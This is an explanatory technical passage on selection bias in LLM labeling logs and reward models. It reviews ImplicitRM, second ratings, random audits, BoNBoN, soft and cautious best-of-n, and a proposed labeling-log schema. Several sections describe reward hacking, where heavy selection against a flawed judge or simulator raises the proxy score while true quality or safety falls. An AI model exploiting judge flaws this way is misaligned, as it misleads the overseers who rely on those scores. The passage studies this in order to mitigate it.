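Chat logs contain many responses on which users gave no feedback. Chai's researchers counted every reply that a user didn't regenerate as good, although some users may have disliked a reply and read on anyway. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study the reverse problem, in which users copy only some of the responses they like, so a user who didn't copy a response may have disliked it or just had no reason to copy it.

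Their method, ImplicitRM, trains one model to estimate the probability p that a user likes a response, and another to estimate the probability t that a user who likes it will copy it. For a response that nobody copied, the probability that the user liked it anyway is

p(1 − t) / (1 − pt).

If p is 0.6 and users copy 20% of the responses they like, the probability that a user liked a response they didn't copy is 55%. If they copy 90%, it falls to 13%. Training alternates between calculating these probabilities and using them as soft labels to update the two models.

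Wang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with explicit ratings, which they turned into simulated copying data. The table shows how much of the variation in the original labels each reward model explained, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied response as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Plain inverse weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
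| Best of the other methods tested | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Plain inverse weighting did poorly because it still treated uncopied responses as bad. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the simplest method shrank from about 0.65 when users copied a tenth of the responses they liked to 0.10 when they copied nine tenths. With another language model as the grader, a Qwen2.5 model trained with ImplicitRM's rewards scored 0.93 on a safety benchmark called HarmBench, compared with 0.84 for the simplest method's rewards.

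These results come from simulated users who never copy a response they dislike. The proof that the method is unbiased also assumes that its probabilities are already correct, which copying data alone can't establish. For example, a response has a 20% copy rate if 80% of users like it and a quarter of those copy it, or if 25% like it and four fifths of those copy it. Telling these cases apart requires other data, such as answers to a short survey or a random prompt for feedback.

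### A second rating of the accepted response

Even a complete log of draws would not remove the winner's curse, because the score that got a response accepted also overstates its quality. A second, independent rating removes this error from the estimate. In the earlier example, where the judge's errors vary as much as true quality does, the highest-scoring of ten responses has an expected score of 2.18 and an expected true quality of 1.09. A second rater's errors did not affect the selection, so they average zero over the selected responses, and the expected second score is 1.09. By my calculation, the mean of second ratings for 400 accepted responses would fall within about 0.13 of the true mean quality 95% of the time.

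The developer has to leave the dataset as it is after the second rating. Dropping responses with low second scores would be another round of selection and would make the remaining second scores too high.

The correction also becomes less effective as the raters share more of their errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected second score is 1.63, and half of the overestimate remains. At a correlation of 1, the second rating removes none of it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that shared working conditions can shift labels in the same direction even when people label independently. A second rater at the end of the same long shift, with the same guidelines and no time to look up sources, is therefore a weak check on the first.

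*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates both points with simulated robots. The robot proposes N short sequences of movements, a physics simulator with deliberate errors scores them, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. The researchers then rescored the chosen movements with an accurate simulator. In a frying-pan task, raising N from 5 to 75 increased the flawed simulator's score from 0.119 to 0.196, while the accurate simulator's score fell from 0.004 to −0.001.

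They also tried filtering out every movement that the flawed simulator predicted to be unsafe. Even with this filter, the number of the same saved decisions in which the robot would have chosen an unsafe movement rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. The filter can't catch unsafe movements that the simulator wrongly predicts to be safe. Similarly, a labeler who can't see a mistake won't catch it by looking again.

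### Keeping every draw

A complete log makes most of the statistical corrections above unnecessary, because it contains the model's outputs from before the annotator selected one. Storage is rarely an obstacle. At ten draws per session and 6 kilobytes per response, 100,000 sessions take up about 6 gigabytes.

Even with the log, an analyst can misestimate the pass rate, because sessions always stop on a success. In the running example, 10% of fresh responses pass. Averaging the pass rates of individual sessions gives about 26%, because short sessions count as much as long ones. Pooling all draws for the prompt gives the correct 10%.

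Pooling across different prompts causes the opposite error, because the hard prompts supply most of the draws. With 100 prompts at an acceptance rate of 0.9 and 100 at a rate of 0.1, labelers read about 1,111 responses and accept 200, or 18%. But a user who sends one of these prompts at random has a 50% chance of an acceptable first reply.

Using only the first draw from each session avoids both problems. The model generates that draw before the labeler has selected anything, and each prompt counts once.

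### Auditing random first draws

A log records only that the labeler rejected a response, not how bad it was. A developer can measure that by having people fully rate a random sample of first draws. The software should choose the prompts before anyone reads the responses, and it should keep the first draw for every prompt it chooses. The raters shouldn't know what the original labeler decided.

Auditing takes little work compared with resampling. A thousand sessions with ten draws each require 10,000 readings, so auditing 400 responses adds only 4% more. If 5% of responses have some defect, 400 audits will usually estimate that rate to within about two percentage points. They also show how often the labeler's first verdict agrees with a careful rating, which the precision calculations require.

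Audits are poor at finding rare defects. If one response in a thousand contains dangerous advice, an audit of 400 responses has a 67% chance of missing it, and a developer would have to audit about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The developer also has to repeat the audit for each new model.

### Training losses that account for selection

A developer who knows the selection rule can also build it into the training method. Gui and colleagues do this for best-of-n with a method called BoNBoN. They aim to train a model whose single response is as good as the best of n responses from the original model.

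The method draws n responses and keeps the best and the worst. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at percentile u by n u^(n−1), so it must favor the best response over the worst by a predictable amount. On average, the log of the ratio between their probabilities rises by

(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

which is 18.15 for n = 8. One part of the loss penalizes the squared distance from this figure. This gives training a finite target even though the best response always beats the worst, a situation in which Bradley–Terry training pushes scores apart without limit.

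This part is flawed because it constrains only the ratio of the best response's probability to the worst's. Training can lower both, as long as the worst's falls further, and Gui and colleagues found that the freed probability tended to go to very long responses. They therefore add ordinary fine-tuning on the best response. Fine-tuning alone barely improved the model, but the combination worked well.

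They tested BoNBoN with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue and summarization, using n = 8. It achieved high win rates with little change in response length. DPO and IPO, a DPO variant with a squared loss, nearly doubled the average length in the versions that won about as often. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind pursue the same goal by training a model to match the best-of-n distribution directly.

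The BoNBoN loss accounts for how many responses the judge compared, but not for the judge's mistakes. In the experiments, the same reward model ranked the training responses and determined the win rates, so any bias it had would have counted as success. The method also needs a fixed number of responses per prompt and a record of the worst one. It has no direct equivalent when annotators resample until a response passes a hard threshold, in which case the target ratio would be infinite.

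### Softer selection

Another approach is to favor high-reward responses less strongly. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks each with a probability proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the response's reward and λ is the temperature. At a low temperature, it almost always picks the highest-reward response, and at a very high one it picks nearly at random.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the result approaches the optimum of the penalized reward objective with β = λ. For rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence of that optimum from the method's output is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. With n = 10 draws and a temperature of λ = 0.5, this bound is 0.14. At λ = 0.1 it is about 550, which guarantees nothing. With few draws, the theory therefore supports gentle selection but not sharp selection.

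Choosing the temperature or the number of draws requires some true ratings. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) present HedgeTune, an algorithm that searches for the point where further selection stops raising true quality. It needs a single calibration set with both the judge's score and the true score of each response, which a random audit provides. In a test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, the researchers made the judge wrong only about the 5% of responses it scored highest. With about 50 or more draws, soft selection with a tuned temperature achieved 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

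Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point, so the algorithm needs to find only one. This does not hold for every judge. Suppose the true reward at percentile u of the judge's ranking is 1 + u − u^20 + u^400. The average true reward is then 1.65 at five draws, 1.35 at ninety and 1.73 at a thousand. A developer with calibration data should therefore plot the whole curve of average true reward against the number of draws.

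Khattar and colleagues tested soft selection with 75 candidates on their robots. The table shows how often the robot completed its task without breaking a safety rule. Without any selection, it did so 43.8% of the time.

| Error in the simulator | Always take the top score | Best soft setting |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
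| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% |

The best setting differed between errors, and very soft selection lost most of the benefit. The researchers call the remedy modest.

### Cautious selection

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize responses that look unfamiliar, on the theory that reward models make their worst mistakes on them. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward, a penalty they call "caution".

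The researchers drew up to 512 answers per question from a three-billion-parameter Llama model and checked the selected answers against the correct ones. They trained the penalty network only on responses to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. MATH-500 has harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Each table cell gives the best accuracy at any number of draws, then the accuracy at 512.

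| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Caution alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Caution greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, the best choice was to ignore the reward model and pick the most familiar response. This result reflects the reward model's poor performance there more than the value of familiarity.

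In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer in the wrong format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. But the penalty can't detect mistakes that the model makes often, because those are familiar too. With human labelers, developers could use the same signal to decide which accepted responses need a second rating, though Yu and colleagues did not test this.

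### What a labeling log should record

Softer or more cautious selection changes which responses a developer picks next, but it can't restore the ones that earlier software deleted. The table lists proposed fields for a labeling log and the bias that each one helps to measure or correct.

| Field | Bias it addresses |
|---|---|
| Every response in order, with its verdict | Accepted responses standing in for the model's usual output |
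| Number of draws | Unknown strength of selection, which the harmonic-number estimator measures |
| Abandoned prompts and the retry limit | Loss of hard prompts |
| Model version, sampling settings and full conversation for each draw | Treating edited prompts or a different model as fresh draws |
| Reason for each retry | Counting server errors and unread responses as rejections |
| Labeler's identity and the time of each verdict | Falling standards, fatigue and the extra influence of lenient labelers |
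| Whether the labeler compared two responses or judged one | Treating inferred pairs as real comparisons |
| Random assignments and their probabilities | Unknown acceptance probabilities in inverse weighting, and the lack of a valid variable for Heckman's method |
| Independent second rating, with the rater's identity | The winner's curse, except for shared errors |
| Full ratings of randomly chosen first draws | Unknown quality of rejected responses |

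Software can fill in most of these fields without taking any of the labeler's time. Recording the reason for a retry takes one click. Random assignments have to be in place before labeling starts because they can't be added afterward. Second ratings and audits can be done later, as long as the software has kept the responses.
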